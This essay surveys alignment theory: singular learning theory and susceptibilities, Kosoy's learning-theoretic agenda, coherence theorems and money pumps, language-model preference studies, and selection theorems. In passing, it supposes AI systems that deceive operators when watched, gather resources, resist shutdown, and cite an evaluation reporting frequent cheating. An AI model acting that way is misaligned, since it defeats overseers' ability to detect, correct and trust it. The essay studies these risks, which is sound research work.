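Mathematicians have worked out λ exactly for only a few families of models. For a real network, researchers estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC), which is λ measured around the solution that training reached. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) introduced the LLC.

Nobody can measure a volume in a billion dimensions directly, so researchers sample settings near the trained weights w\*. They draw each setting w with probability proportional to

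exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖²),

where β is usually 1/log n and γ sets how strongly the samples stay near w\*. The estimate is then

LLC ≈ nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w\*).

For L = w² with γ = 0, the samples follow a normal distribution with variance 1/(2nβ). Their average loss equals this variance, so multiplying it by nβ gives the correct value, 1/2. The same calculation for w⁴ gives 1/4.

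The usual sampler is gradient descent with random noise added at every step. It needs only a loss and its gradients, so it can run on almost any neural network. But *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that the sampler isn't guaranteed to converge, and that tuning it can take a lot of effort when the right answer is unknown.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found a further problem. In Pythia-1B, a transformer with about a billion parameters, the standard sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size. The samples no longer made the same predictions as the trained model, so they described a different region of weight space. When the researchers kept the samples close enough to the trained model to prevent this, the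 samples reflected little except that restriction.

### Stages of training

Despite these difficulties, LLC estimates have matched visible changes in small networks. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters on sequences of 16 numerical input-output pairs. In each sequence, a hidden rule from a fixed list linked the inputs to the outputs. A transformer could learn a general method that works for any rule or memorise the list.

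With a list of intermediate length, the transformers first approached the general method and later moved to the memorised one, which made them worse at rules not on the list. Carroll and colleagues explain this by the trade-off above. The general method is simpler but slightly less accurate on the training rules, so it does better early in training and the memorised method does better later. Their LLC estimates supported this explanation. A developer who tested such a model halfway through training would have seen it generalise better than the final model did.

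*Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that the LLC has also captured differences in complexity between models that were trained under different settings but had similar training losses.

### From reading structure to choosing it

One number for a whole network reveals little about its parts. Researchers therefore also measure susceptibilities, a term from physics, where it describes responses such as the change in a material's magnetisation when someone applies a magnetic field. Here, a susceptibility measures how some property φ of the network would respond to a small change h in the training data:

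χ = (1/nβ) · ∂E[φ]/∂h ≈ −Cov(φ, ∂L/∂h).

E and Cov are the average and covariance over weight settings near the trained ones. Researchers can calculate the covariance form from samples around the existing network, without retraining it on the changed data. A common choice of φ is how much the loss rises when only one component's weights vary.

In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 15 million parameters to generate 16-by-16 grids in which filled squares form a connected path from bottom to top. Using susceptibilities, they predicted that grids with fewer filled squares would make this rule easier to learn. To test this, they retrained the model, which learned to form paths faster from data biased toward sparse grids and slower from data biased toward dense ones. In a second experiment, with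 a transformer that simulated moving grains, a susceptibility changed sign at about the time the network learned to handle collisions.

*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) reverses the calculation to find changes to the data that would produce a desired change in the network's structure. If dh is a list of small changes to the data and dμ is the list of resulting changes in structure, then dμ = χ dh, where χ is now a table of susceptibilities. The data changes for a desired dμ are then dh = χ⁺ dμ, where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ, the closest thing the table has to an inverse.

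They tried this on a language model with 3 million parameters that develops a circuit for completing repeated patterns, like the "Harry Potter" circuit that other researchers compared in a transformer and Mamba. The circuit formed earlier when they gave more weight to the words identified by the calculation, and later or not at all when they gave those words less weight.

In another experiment, transformers had to judge whether brackets were properly nested. A network can track the nesting or check only that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. The second method wrongly accepts "))((", but both methods were perfect on the training data. Wang and Murfet calculated which examples would raise the LLC of one method more than the other's. These were strings that were almost properly nested or had almost equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Retraining with more or fewer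 of these examples changed the share of networks that learned each method.

### The case for using it in alignment

The two bracket methods are a harmless example of a problem that Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, consider central to alignment. They observe that most alignment techniques work by shaping the training data, which influence the algorithm that forms inside the network. That algorithm determines what the network does in new situations. Two networks can do equally well in training with different algorithms, so standard tests can't guarantee that a deployed network is safe.

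Suppose the data allow a simple, misaligned solution and a complex, aligned one. Even if the aligned solution has lower loss, a Bayesian learner favours the misaligned one until it has seen enough data. In the case above, the switch to the aligned solution took 1.4 million examples. If the gap in loss were a thousand times smaller, because the data rarely distinguished the two solutions, it would take about 2.1 billion.

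If the data never distinguish two hypotheses, as with the translator and the human simulator in the diamond vault, no amount of data will be enough to choose between them. A Bayesian learner already has the kind of complexity penalty that Christiano and colleagues considered for that case, but the penalty could favor the wrong hypothesis.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that developers who align systems through data need to understand how data shape a network's algorithm. They acknowledge the opposing views that this understanding may be unnecessary or out of reach. They also leave open how often the misaligned solution is the simpler one. Gathering resources or control helps with many tasks, so a general habit of doing so might be simpler than a separate strategy for each. But an honest policy could also be simpler than a deceptive one that has to keep track of when someone is watching.

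### How far the theory reaches

The theory requires a parametric model, one defined by adjustable numbers, which excludes few learned systems. Transformers, Mamba and diffusion models all qualify, but a hand-written set of rules with nothing to adjust does not. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026) even applies susceptibilities to noisy versions of simple idealised computers whose internal structure the researchers knew exactly. The LLC also stays the same under any smooth change in how the parameters are written down, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains.

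A much bigger assumption is that training finds the solutions the Bayesian posterior favours. Developers train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a small random batch of examples. SGD follows one path from one starting point and never compares all possible settings. Wang and Murfet call the assumption a hypothesis, though they count their own results as evidence for it.

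Some theory also supports this. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) analyses noisy gradient descent after it has reached a perfect fit and drifts among equally good parameter settings. The noise moves it toward more singular regions, where a Bayesian posterior would also concentrate. However, the paper assumes a mathematically convenient kind of noise, whereas the noise in SGD comes from the random choice of training examples.

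The LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss, so it also fails to cover some of the pauses between stages of training. Levine describes simple networks that pause near saddle points, where the loss is flat but can still fall in some direction. The software still returns a number at these points, even though the definition doesn't hold. Ji and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how far a changed network's predictions depart from those of the trained one. Any saved network is then a minimum by construction, but the result no longer bears directly on which solution training will reach.

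SLT also originally assumed a fixed loss on data that don't depend on the learner. In reinforcement learning, a system's own actions determine what data it sees. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to this case. It replaces the loss with regret, the gap between the best achievable average reward and the system's own, and reweights each recorded episode by how likely the system would be to produce it under different weights. With these changes, it proves a version of the free energy formula.

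The proof assumes that no single episode can score higher than the best policy's average. This is true in a maze with fixed rules but false in most games of chance. For example, if a win scores 1, a loss scores 0, and the best policy wins half the time, its average is 0.5, and every win exceeds that.

Elliott and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated mouse looking for cheese in an 11-by-11 grid. The network that controlled the mouse had 15 convolutional layers and no attention. In 40 per cent of episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it was in a random place. Across 25 training runs, the mouse typically went through three stages.

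| Stage | What the mouse did | Average LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moved up or left at random | 28 |
| 2 | Headed for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it was on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Went straight to the cheese | 329 |

Regret fell sharply between stages while the LLC rose, as the theory predicted. Stopping training at stage 2 would have produced a competent mouse with the wrong goal. The individual estimates varied considerably, with a standard deviation of 85 in the last stage. The link between SGD and the posterior is also still unproven in reinforcement learning, as it is elsewhere.

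The theory is even harder to apply to continual learning. Elliott and colleagues let the mouse's behaviour change during training, but the maze and the reward stayed the same. When a system keeps learning from a changing world, there is no single loss to multiply by n in the free energy formula. Researchers could still freeze a copy of the system and estimate its LLC on data of their choice, but they couldn't use the formula to predict which solution the system would move to next.

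Even when all the assumptions hold, λ/n describes errors only on data from the same source as the training data. Levine stresses that the theory does not ensure that the chosen solution does what its developers intended in new circumstances, where safety problems are most likely.

### Something changed, but what?

Ji and colleagues point out that measurements of geometry can't by themselves show which computation a change reflects. A jump in the LLC might mean that a network has learned to balance brackets or to deceive its operators. Elliott and colleagues could interpret the jumps in their experiment because they could list what the mouse would do in each of the 14,520 possible positions. Wang and Murfet knew both bracket algorithms in advance.

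The researchers therefore compared the geometry of Pythia-1B with a circuit they had found by other means. The circuit predicts the right closing bracket in a nested sequence. They identified 26 of the model's 144 components as part of it by removing components and observing the effect. They then measured the geometry around every component at 154 points in training.

At the end of training, the components with high LLC estimates tended to be the ones whose removal mattered most. The rank correlation was 0.64, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It fell to 0.16 for brackets from natural text, where the researchers hadn't identified the circuit.

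The results over the course of training were less encouraging. Ji and colleagues measured how sharply the loss rises, on average, when a component's weights move. Changes in this sharpness had a typical correlation of 0.51 with changes in the component's importance. But they correlated almost as well, at 0.50, with the median importance of all components, so they mostly followed a trend across the whole model.

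A second measure, closer to the LLC, counts the directions in which a component's weights can't move freely. It was more specific to each component, but its correlation with importance was only 0.09 for the 26 components in the circuit. Those components had become more important by acting more strongly along directions that were already constrained, which doesn't change the count. Someone using this measure to watch for a dangerous mechanism could have missed the mechanism's growth.

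Susceptibilities reveal more than the LLC because they connect particular components to particular data, but a person still has to work out what the connection means. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) adds that susceptibilities describe an idealised posterior around the current weights and don't show what the network does when training continues.

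### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, first set out in 2018, is more abstract and does not assume that a system has a network or weights. Kosoy wants a mathematical theory of agents that learn about an unknown environment while acting in it, so that researchers can define a safe agent and prove that a design meets the definition. Her main tool is the regret bound, a proof that an agent will do almost as well as if it had known its environment from the start. Such a bound covers a class of environments and applies to any agent that meets its conditions.

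No agent can be guaranteed to learn to do well in every environment. Suppose one of two buttons gives a reward of 1 each day and the other destroys the agent, and the agent can't tell which is which. Whatever it does, it will do badly in at least one of the two possible cases. Kosoy has studied agents that can hand such decisions to an adviser who knows which actions to avoid.

A real environment is also more complicated than any description the agent can hold. Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to deal with this. In their theory, a hypothesis H is a set of probability distributions, so it can leave parts of the world undescribed. The agent chooses the policy π that maximizes the expected value of the outcome, U, under the worst distribution in H for that policy: max_π min_{μ∈H} E_μ[U], where the expectation depends on π.

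This generality leaves little to measure. Researchers with a copy of Pythia-1B can estimate its LLC, however imperfectly. They can't apply a regret bound to Pythia-1B until they show that the model meets the bound's conditions, and there is no established way to do that for a trained language model. Elliott and colleagues cite Kosoy's work as an example of guarantees that assume learning gets close enough to the best policy, but their mouse spent long stretches of training heading for the corner instead of following that policy.

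## Do coherence theorems predict how any capable system will behave?

Kosoy's regret bounds apply only to agents shown to meet their conditions. According to coherence arguments, any sufficiently capable agent will come to meet one particular set of conditions on its own, because otherwise it would keep losing things it values. If so, researchers can treat a system of unknown design as a maximiser of expected value, which is the assumption behind the earlier inequality about deception.

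### From preferences to a utility function

The conditions come from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns an agent that chooses between lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The theorem has four axioms:

1. Completeness: for any lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X.
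2. Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
3. Independence: if it prefers X to Y, then it also prefers a chance p of X to the same chance of Y, when it would get Z otherwise.
4. Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function u assigns each outcome o a number so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, Σ p(o)u(o).

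Suppose an agent prefers a holiday to a bicycle and a bicycle to a pen. We can set u(holiday) = 1 and u(pen) = 0. If the agent is indifferent between the bicycle and a gamble that gives a 70 per cent chance of the holiday and otherwise the pen, then u(bicycle) = 0.7, so it won't swap the bicycle for the same gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the holiday. The theorem shows only that the agent chooses as if it calculated expected utilities, and it needn't actually calculate them.

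The theorem gives no reason for an agent to satisfy the axioms. The usual argument for satisfying them is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a penny for any trade it prefers. It starts with an apple. A trader sells it a cherry for the apple and a penny, then a banana for the cherry and a penny, then the original apple for the banana and a penny. The agent is back where it started but three pennies poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

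The agent could have kept the apple and the pennies, so it has followed a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy would have been better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

### The step to AI

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro wrote that a system can always represent its preferences by expected utility unless it has "vulnerabilities" that cost it resources without benefit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, made a similar case in 2017 and appealed to a "large family of coherence theorems" that point to the same properties. The argument has two premises:

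1. An agent that no utility function can represent is liable to follow dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems won't follow dominated strategies.

The conclusion is that the choices of sufficiently advanced AI systems can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Neither premise involves a network, a training method or language, so the argument should hold for any architecture if it holds at all. Many of its proponents go on to predict that such systems will gather resources and resist being shut down.

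### A utility function for any behaviour

Rohin Shah objected in 2018 that the conclusion, even if true, rules out no behaviour. For any system, we can define a utility function u that equals 1 for the exact history of everything the system does over its lifetime and 0 for every other history, and the system will have maximised u. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts this point and credits it to Shah. A robot that spins in circles until its battery dies maximises some utility function, and so does a robot that takes over a power station to keep spinning.

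The money pump argument has the same gap. The agent has wasted three pennies if it cares about fruit and pennies, but it may have got exactly what it wanted if it cares about the sequence of trades. The axioms don't specify what an agent's preferences are about, so an observer has to decide that before calling any behaviour a mistake.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021) also argues against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. As her title indicates, she defends a pressure toward goals, which is weaker than a logical guarantee.

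One way to get predictions about behavior from the theorem is to consider only simple utility functions. A function that singles out one history is long because it must contain a description of that history, while "more money is better" is short and predicts a lot. But the theorem doesn't imply that an advanced system's utility function will be simple, so this has to be a separate premise.

### Options that an agent cannot rank

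Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, disputes the first premise. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he examined the results that people usually cite and found the premise in none of them.

| Result | What it establishes | Why it doesn't supply the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms have an expected-utility representation | Nothing about dominated strategies |
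| Dutch book arguments | Beliefs that break the rules of probability expose an agent to a sure loss | No constraint on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | No constraint on preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy avoids domination only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities | Assumes complete and transitive preferences |

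Thornley thinks an advanced agent could do without the completeness axiom, which requires it to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. An agent offered two things has to do something, but it can act without either preferring one or being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose either, and will reliably choose whichever pot gets an extra dollar. Someone else might be unable to choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg might not help. Thornley calls this second way of lacking a preference a preferential gap.

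An agent with a gap also seems open to a money pump. Suppose it holds the egg and a dollar. A trader offers the album for both, and the agent accepts, since it doesn't prefer what it has to the album. The trader then offers just the egg for the album. The agent has no preference here either, so it might accept again and lose the dollar it could have kept along with the egg.

The agent can avoid this loss by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It turned down the egg and the dollar together, so it won't accept the egg alone, and it keeps the album. Keeping the album isn't a sacrifice, because the agent never preferred the egg to it. The agent's preferences are still incomplete, so no utility function represents them.

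John Wentworth had suggested a simpler rule, which is to trade only for something strictly better. This also prevents the loss, but an agent holding the egg would refuse the album even if it knew it could later swap the album for the egg and a dollar.

Thornley proves that his rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones. Suppose the agent gives up A for a later choice between B and C. The rule could force it to act against its preferences only by excluding B as worse than A and leaving C, which is worse than B. But by transitivity C would also be worse than A, so an agent that looked ahead would have kept A.

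Thornley corrected the rule after a reader found a case it handled badly. Suppose an agent turns down X for a gamble that is better on average, and the gamble goes badly. If it is then offered a slightly worse version of X that still beats what it has, the original rule would make it refuse. The corrected rule applies only when the agent has learned nothing new about the outcomes since turning down the earlier option.

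### What the replies add

In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives money-pump arguments for all four axioms. His argument for completeness adds a premise he calls decision-tree separability, which is that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still available. Once the agent holds the album, the egg and dollar are no longer available, so they can't make it irrational to accept the egg alone. But the two trades together are irrational, and Gustafsson assumes that an irrational series of choices must contain at least one irrational choice, so the first trade must be irrational. From this he derives a general rule against such trades and uses it to build a money pump that an agent with incomplete preferences can't escape.

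Thornley replies that this argument is about what rationality requires, but a forecast needs a premise about what AI systems will do. That premise would have to be that an advanced system's choices never depend on options it has already given up. Any system that remembers its past offers and follows Thornley's rule is a counterexample. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms rely on completeness, so they don't apply to such a system either.

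In the comments on Thornley's post, several people object to his title, since the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is plainly about coherence in some sense. This is mostly a dispute about words, because the theorem still doesn't state the first premise.

A more substantial reply is that only outward behaviour matters. Each time the agent gives something up, its rule restricts what it can choose later, so after enough decisions the agent may look as if it had complete preferences all along. Thornley agrees that this could happen after a wide enough variety of decisions, but says it might take a very long time or never happen. The reply therefore works only if the agent has already faced enough varied decisions.

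Another commenter considers an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. It might pick C over A, then pay a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A, ending up with A but two pennies poorer. An agent that foresaw these offers would take A at the start. But Thornley writes in the same discussion that he is now less convinced that advanced AI systems will know in advance what trades they'll be offered. He accepts that this may be a reason to expect transitive preferences, though he also mentions reasons against it. I think this is the most important concession in the exchange, because a real system has to act without knowing its future offers.

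The second premise has problems too. Some losses may never arise because nobody offers the trades that would lead to them, and making every preference consistent takes computation that could use more resources than it saves. On the other hand, one commenter notes that an agent surrounded by hostile ones can't always refuse a bad offer. How much coherence a system needs therefore depends on its surroundings as well as its abilities.

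Without completeness, a set of utility functions can still represent an agent's preferences if the other axioms hold in a suitable form. The agent prefers X to Y when every function in the set ranks X higher, and does not rank them when the functions disagree. Such an agent could behave quite differently from one with a single utility function. Thornley has since proposed incomplete preferences as a way to keep AI systems from resisting shutdown.

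### Do language models have coherent preferences?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether utility functions describe the choices of 23 language models. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked the models which of two outcomes they preferred. They usually asked each question ten times and presented the options in both orders.

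They then fitted a model in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ². The chance of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time. If a language model's preferences went in circles, no set of means would fit them well.

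The fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25 per cent if every choice were a coin toss. The utility of a lottery also came closer to the average utility of its outcomes, as the theorem requires. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60 per cent of the time.

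Later work supports the main trend. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found the same link between capability and coherence when it inferred preferences from models' choices in new tests instead of asking about them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), utilities fitted to seven newer models predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. However, that paper's subtitle refers to a "utility-behavior gap", and *AI Revealed Preferences* cites another 2026 study in which models' revealed preferences were only moderately coherent.

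Numerical judgements are harder to reconcile. If a person would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a vase, they should pay $10 to swap the vase for the lamp. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked language models for such estimates and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise them. These were judgements about what a person would want, so they are only indirect evidence about the models' own preferences.

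The experiments also provide little evidence about completeness, the axiom in dispute. Mazeika and colleagues told models to answer only "A" or "B", and took decisiveness as a sign of completeness. Some models always chose the same letter for certain pairs, whichever outcome it stood for. The researchers interpreted this as indifference, and counting it as a 50–50 preference improved the fit. But a model with a preferential gap might answer the same way. To distinguish indifference from a gap, researchers would have to improve one option slightly and check whether the model then reliably chose it.

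One of their own results points away from coherence. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and other sums later, and found that larger models discounted the future more hyperbolically, as people tend to. Suppose an agent divides the value of a reward n months away by 1 + 0.2n. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,100 in a month, which is worth only $917 to it. But it prefers $1,100 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12, because these are worth $306 and $294. If it still discounts this way a year later, it will prefer the $1,000, so a trader could charge it once to switch to the later reward and again to switch back. A system can therefore avoid cyclic preferences among outcomes and still be open to a different money pump.

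### Are the errors of abler models more systematic?

An agent with coherent preferences that differ from its operators' should fail in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models do. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far a model's average output is from the right answer, and variance is how much its outputs scatter around that average. Suppose the right answer is 0. A model that always outputs 3 has an average squared error of 9, all from bias. A model that outputs 3 half the time and −3 the other half has the same average squared error, all from variance. The researchers call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence".

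They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This wasn't only because harder questions need more reasoning. Among attempts at the same question, longer ones were more incoherent than shorter ones, although their accuracy was similar.

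The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more systematic on easy questions and less systematic on the hardest, though the trend on hard questions was noisy. When transformers learned a simple artificial task, imitating an optimiser step by step, variance accounted for a larger share of the error as the models grew. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

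Error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, can rise even as a model becomes less erratic. If bias² falls from 6 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, for example, the share rises from 40 to 67 per cent. Averaging several attempts reduced error-incoherence, and a developer could build that averaging into a system. The models tested date from 2025, and METR's later evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol found frequent cheating, which is at least a recurring kind of failure.

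These results don't contradict those of Mazeika and colleagues, because a model can rank outcomes consistently and still make scattered mistakes in a long programming task. But they weaken the inference from coherent preferences to coherent action, and any forecast that a system will pursue its own goals depends on that inference.

### A forecast for an unknown design

Suppose a company plans to let an AI agent of unknown design trade spare parts. If its developers trained it on its profits, and other traders look for ways to exploit it, the agent probably won't keep buying back the same part at a loss, because training would have penalised that habit whatever the agent's architecture. This prediction depends on knowing that the agent's performance is measured in money, and on the agent having encountered such trades often enough to learn from them.

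This forecast doesn't imply that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes, or that it has preferences about anything beyond the trades. It could handle money consistently and still send erratic messages to suppliers. Claims that a capable agent must contain a model of the world or seek power need separate theorems.

The agent might still turn out to be an expected-utility maximiser. One commenter on Thornley's post suggests that such maximisers are a simple and natural kind of agent, so people trying to build the most powerful agent they can will probably get something close to one. Thornley thinks this could well be right. He mainly disputes that a powerful agent that starts out with incomplete preferences will be driven to complete them. If he is right, the company can't infer the agent's preferences from its ability and would have to find out what preferences its training had produced.

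## What must any capable system contain, according to selection theorems?

A trading agent could store a list of prices that have worked before, or it could represent why prices move. Its owner would like to know which, even if nobody understands the agent's design. *Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021) proposes looking for mathematical results that answer such questions. A selection theorem describes what structure a system will have if a process selected it for performing well across a broad class of environments. The process could be evolution, gradient descent or a market that bankrupts unprofitable firms.

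Wentworth came to selection theorems partly through biology. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he points out that biologists describe the bacterium E. coli as gathering information, keeping an internal model of its surroundings and making decisions, although they model it as a simple dynamical system. He wants theorems that show whether a system has goals or a model of the world, what form these take and how they relate to its physical parts. He considers coherence theorems early examples that fall short of this.

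DragonGod, who reviewed Wentworth's post, compares selection theorems to a well-known limit on sorting. Ten items can be arranged in 10! = 3,628,800 orders. Each comparison has two possible results, so c comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᶜ orders. A program that sorts ten items by comparing them therefore needs at least 22 comparisons in the worst case, whatever computer it runs on. DragonGod expects selection theorems to hold for new architectures in the same way, but doubts that every powerful system is an agent, since a language model trained only to predict text may not be one.

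### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed that any regulator that is as successful and simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. For example, the weather and the heating together determine the indoor temperature, and a good thermostat keeps that temperature as predictable as possible.

Suppose that in the same weather the thermostat sometimes produces 19 degrees and sometimes 21. Always producing whichever is more common overall would make the temperature more predictable, so the best thermostat produces one temperature for each kind of weather. If its heating still varies in the same weather, that variation is pointless because it doesn't change the temperature. The simplest of the best thermostats therefore sets the heating R from the weather S by a fixed rule, R = f(S), and Conant and Ashby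 call this a model of the weather.

Wentworth objects in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that f could copy its input. It could also ignore its input and always choose the same heating. The proof also assumes that the regulator knows S perfectly, so it never has to work S out. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that this definition of a model covers systems that don't use one. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, defend a different version, in which an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having a model. But being able to interpret a regulator this way gives an engineer little reason to expect it to contain a component that makes predictions.

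Wentworth's repair adds a memory and a set of possible tasks. The regulator receives data X, stores a memory M, and later receives data Y that determine which task it faces. For example, a forecaster reads a barometer (X) in the evening and writes a note (M). In the morning, somebody offers her a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price (Y) she couldn't have known in advance.

If one barometer reading implies a 30 per cent chance of rain and another implies 40 per cent, she should refuse a 35-cent ticket after the first reading and buy it after the second, so her notes must differ. Two readings that both imply 30 per cent never require different decisions, so the shortest adequate note is the same for both. In general, M must encode exactly P(S | X), the probabilities of the system's states given the early data.

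This proof assumes that the regulator decides optimally, must store information for later, is under pressure to store as little as possible, and faces tasks varied enough that any two different sets of probabilities sometimes require different choices. Neural networks are rarely optimal, and they usually don't have to minimise what they store. Without that pressure, M would still determine the probabilities, but it could also contain much other information, and a researcher would have to find the relevant part.

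### Agents that cope with change

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a stronger result in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They measured an agent's regret, the gap between its expected score and the best possible one, as the environment changed. In their example, a doctor who sorts patients by risk moves to a ward where everyone has already had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor can't practise on the new patients first, so making good decisions there requires knowing how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases affect the symptoms. Ordinary records may not reveal this, because a correlation between two things is usually compatible with either one causing the other.

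The proof shows how to recover these causal relations from the agent's decisions. Suppose it is worth flagging a patient as high-risk only if the chance of disease is above 50 per cent, and let p be the unknown chance of disease on an ordinary ward. An observer asks the agent what it would do if an accident gave the disease to a random fraction q of the patients, making the chance of disease q + (1 − q)p. If an optimal agent starts flagging patients at q = 0.375, p must be 0.2. By combining changes to different variables, the observer can also work out which of them influence which others.

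For an optimal agent in almost all environments, this recovers every causal relation that affects the score. If the agent has small regret, the recovered model's error grows in proportion to the regret, and the model may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also recovered approximate causal models from simulated agents in 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden variables.

The agent must cope with all changes of this kind to every relevant variable, though it can know which change has occurred. A bigger restriction is that its decisions can't influence the environment. This allows diagnosis but excludes a robot that moves objects around, along with most agents that worry safety researchers. Richens and Everitt expect the proof could be extended to agents that influence their environment.

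### Recovering a world from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers agents that act on an environment with a finite number of states, where action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). A world model is an estimate of these probabilities. The agent receives goals made of several steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. The depth n of a goal is its number of steps. An agent with failure rate δ succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability.

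Suppose a robot knows how often a sticky door opens when pushed, and an observer wants to learn this probability p. The observer offers the robot two ways to succeed:

- Press button A, then push the door on 20 separate occasions and have it open at most k times.
- Press button B, then do the same and have it open more than k times.

The robot can't affect whether the door opens, so it should choose the likelier result, and its first action shows which one it chose. The observer raises k from zero and notes when the robot switches from B to A. If p = 0.3, the chance of at most five openings is 0.42 and of at most six is 0.61. A perfect robot therefore switches at six, which gives the estimate 6/20 = 0.3. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch at five, six or seven, so the estimate would be between 0.25 and 0.35.

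For an estimate P̂ of any transition probability P, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

| True probability P | Goal depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.060 |
| 0.2 | 10,001 | 0.1 | 0.006 |
| 0.2 | 101 | 0.9 | 0.179 |
| 0.2 | 10,001 | 0.9 | 0.018 |
| 0.001 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.005 |

Even an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate must encode an accurate model if its goals are long enough. But in the last row, the possible error is nearly five times the event's probability, so the agent could act as if that event, perhaps a rare accident, never happens.

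The theorem doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal even though its choices reveal nothing definite about the transition probabilities. It needs to know which action is best but not how likely that action is to work.

According to one selection theorem, a general agent must have a world model. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites this result in arguing that developers should give language agents an explicit world model. But the theorem covers any sufficiently capable agent, including one that acquired a world model without developers explicitly building it, so it doesn't settle whether building one explicitly is better.

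### Chance, hidden states and average performance

The theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random, sees the full state of its environment and meets the limit on failures for every goal of the given depth, though the proof needs only a small set of these goals. Richens and colleagues also tested agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The recovered models still had a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to achieve goals of greater depth n.

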